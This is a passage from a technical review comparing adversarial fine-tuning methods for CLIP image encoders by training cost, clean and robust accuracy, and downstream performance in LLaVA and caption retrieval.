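| Method | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | Memory per GPU (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 90.58 | 2 | 3.02 | 6.01 |
| QT-AFT | 99.68 | 2 | 3.32 | 6.01 |
| TeCoA | 24.49 | 10 | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| TRAG | 49.28 | 5 | 4.11 | 7.32 |
| AGFT | 27.44 | 10 | 4.57 | 5.44 |
| PMG-AFT | 36.93 | 10 | 6.15 | 8.00 |
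| TGA-ZSR | 44.59 | 10 | 7.43 | 8.17 |

The number of attack steps explains most of the differences in time per epoch. Each attack step and each weight update requires one forward and backward pass through the encoder, so each image needs three passes for TeCoA with its usual two attack steps, six for TRAG and eleven for FARE. All three methods take 8.2 minutes per epoch for each of these passes, so the penalties in FARE and TRAG add almost no time. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR take 12 and 15 minutes per pass because their additional penalties require more computation on clean images.

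QT-AFT's total excludes the time spent generating its captions, which took ten days on two GPUs. Unless the captions already exist, it is by far the slowest method in the table. SAFT, which trains on several descriptions of each class, needs the most memory. Zhang and colleagues report 38,839 MB for SAFT, 21,253 MB for TGA-ZSR and 13,977 MB for TeCoA. Their training times are less reliable, since they list PMG-AFT as faster than TeCoA even though PMG-AFT does everything TeCoA does and more.

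Apart from the captions, these computing requirements are small. The total time for ViT-B/32 ranges from three to seven and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards, and every method produces an encoder of the same size and speed. Computing requirements should rarely determine the choice of method unless memory is short or the encoder is much larger.

### Choosing a method

TRAG has the best balance of clean and robust zero-shot classification accuracy at every budget and on every encoder in the comparison. Its main drawback is that the evidence comes from its developers. For someone who wants a method that other groups have tested, the better choice is FARE or AGFT, with fine-tuning on ImageNet or a similarly large dataset instead of TinyImageNet.

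FARE is better if clean accuracy matters most and the expected attacks are small, especially when the classes are closely related, like makes of car or species of flower. It is also the fastest to train and needs no labels. AGFT is better if robustness matters most, or if the encoder must withstand changes of 4/255, provided the application doesn't rely on the model's probabilities, which AGFT flattens.

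If the application only needs the classes of the source dataset, a method that trains on labels is better. On ImageNet at 2/255, TRAG scores 71.16% on clean images and 41.48% under attack, compared with 56.87% and 23.80% for FARE. A well-trained TeCoA model is a simpler option.

In chatbots that use CLIP's image encoder, QT-AFT performs about as well as FARE and TRAG, and all three do much better than the other methods. With LLaVA, QT-AFT's CIDEr score for captions of clean COCO images is 117.91, slightly higher than FARE's and TRAG's, though TRAG scores highest under the stronger attack. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA invents objects, by asking it whether particular objects were present in a picture. It scored 84.5 with the original CLIP, 75.9 with TeCoA and 80.8 with FARE, both trained at 2/255, so FARE recovered 57% of the points lost with TeCoA.

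TRAG and QT-AFT are also the strongest methods for matching images with captions. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CC3M, TRAG ranked the right caption first for 81.1% of clean Flickr30k images and QT-AFT for 80.6%, compared with 82.6% for the original CLIP and 69.2% for TeCoA. Under attack at 2/255, TRAG scored 58.7% and QT-AFT 55.1%.

None of these methods is a safe choice as it stands for satellite images or others that look nothing like the source dataset. FARE can train on unlabelled images, so a developer could add such images to the fine-tuning data to limit drift on them directly. The experiments here don't test this, and the developer would have to measure both clean and robust accuracy on those images before using the encoder.
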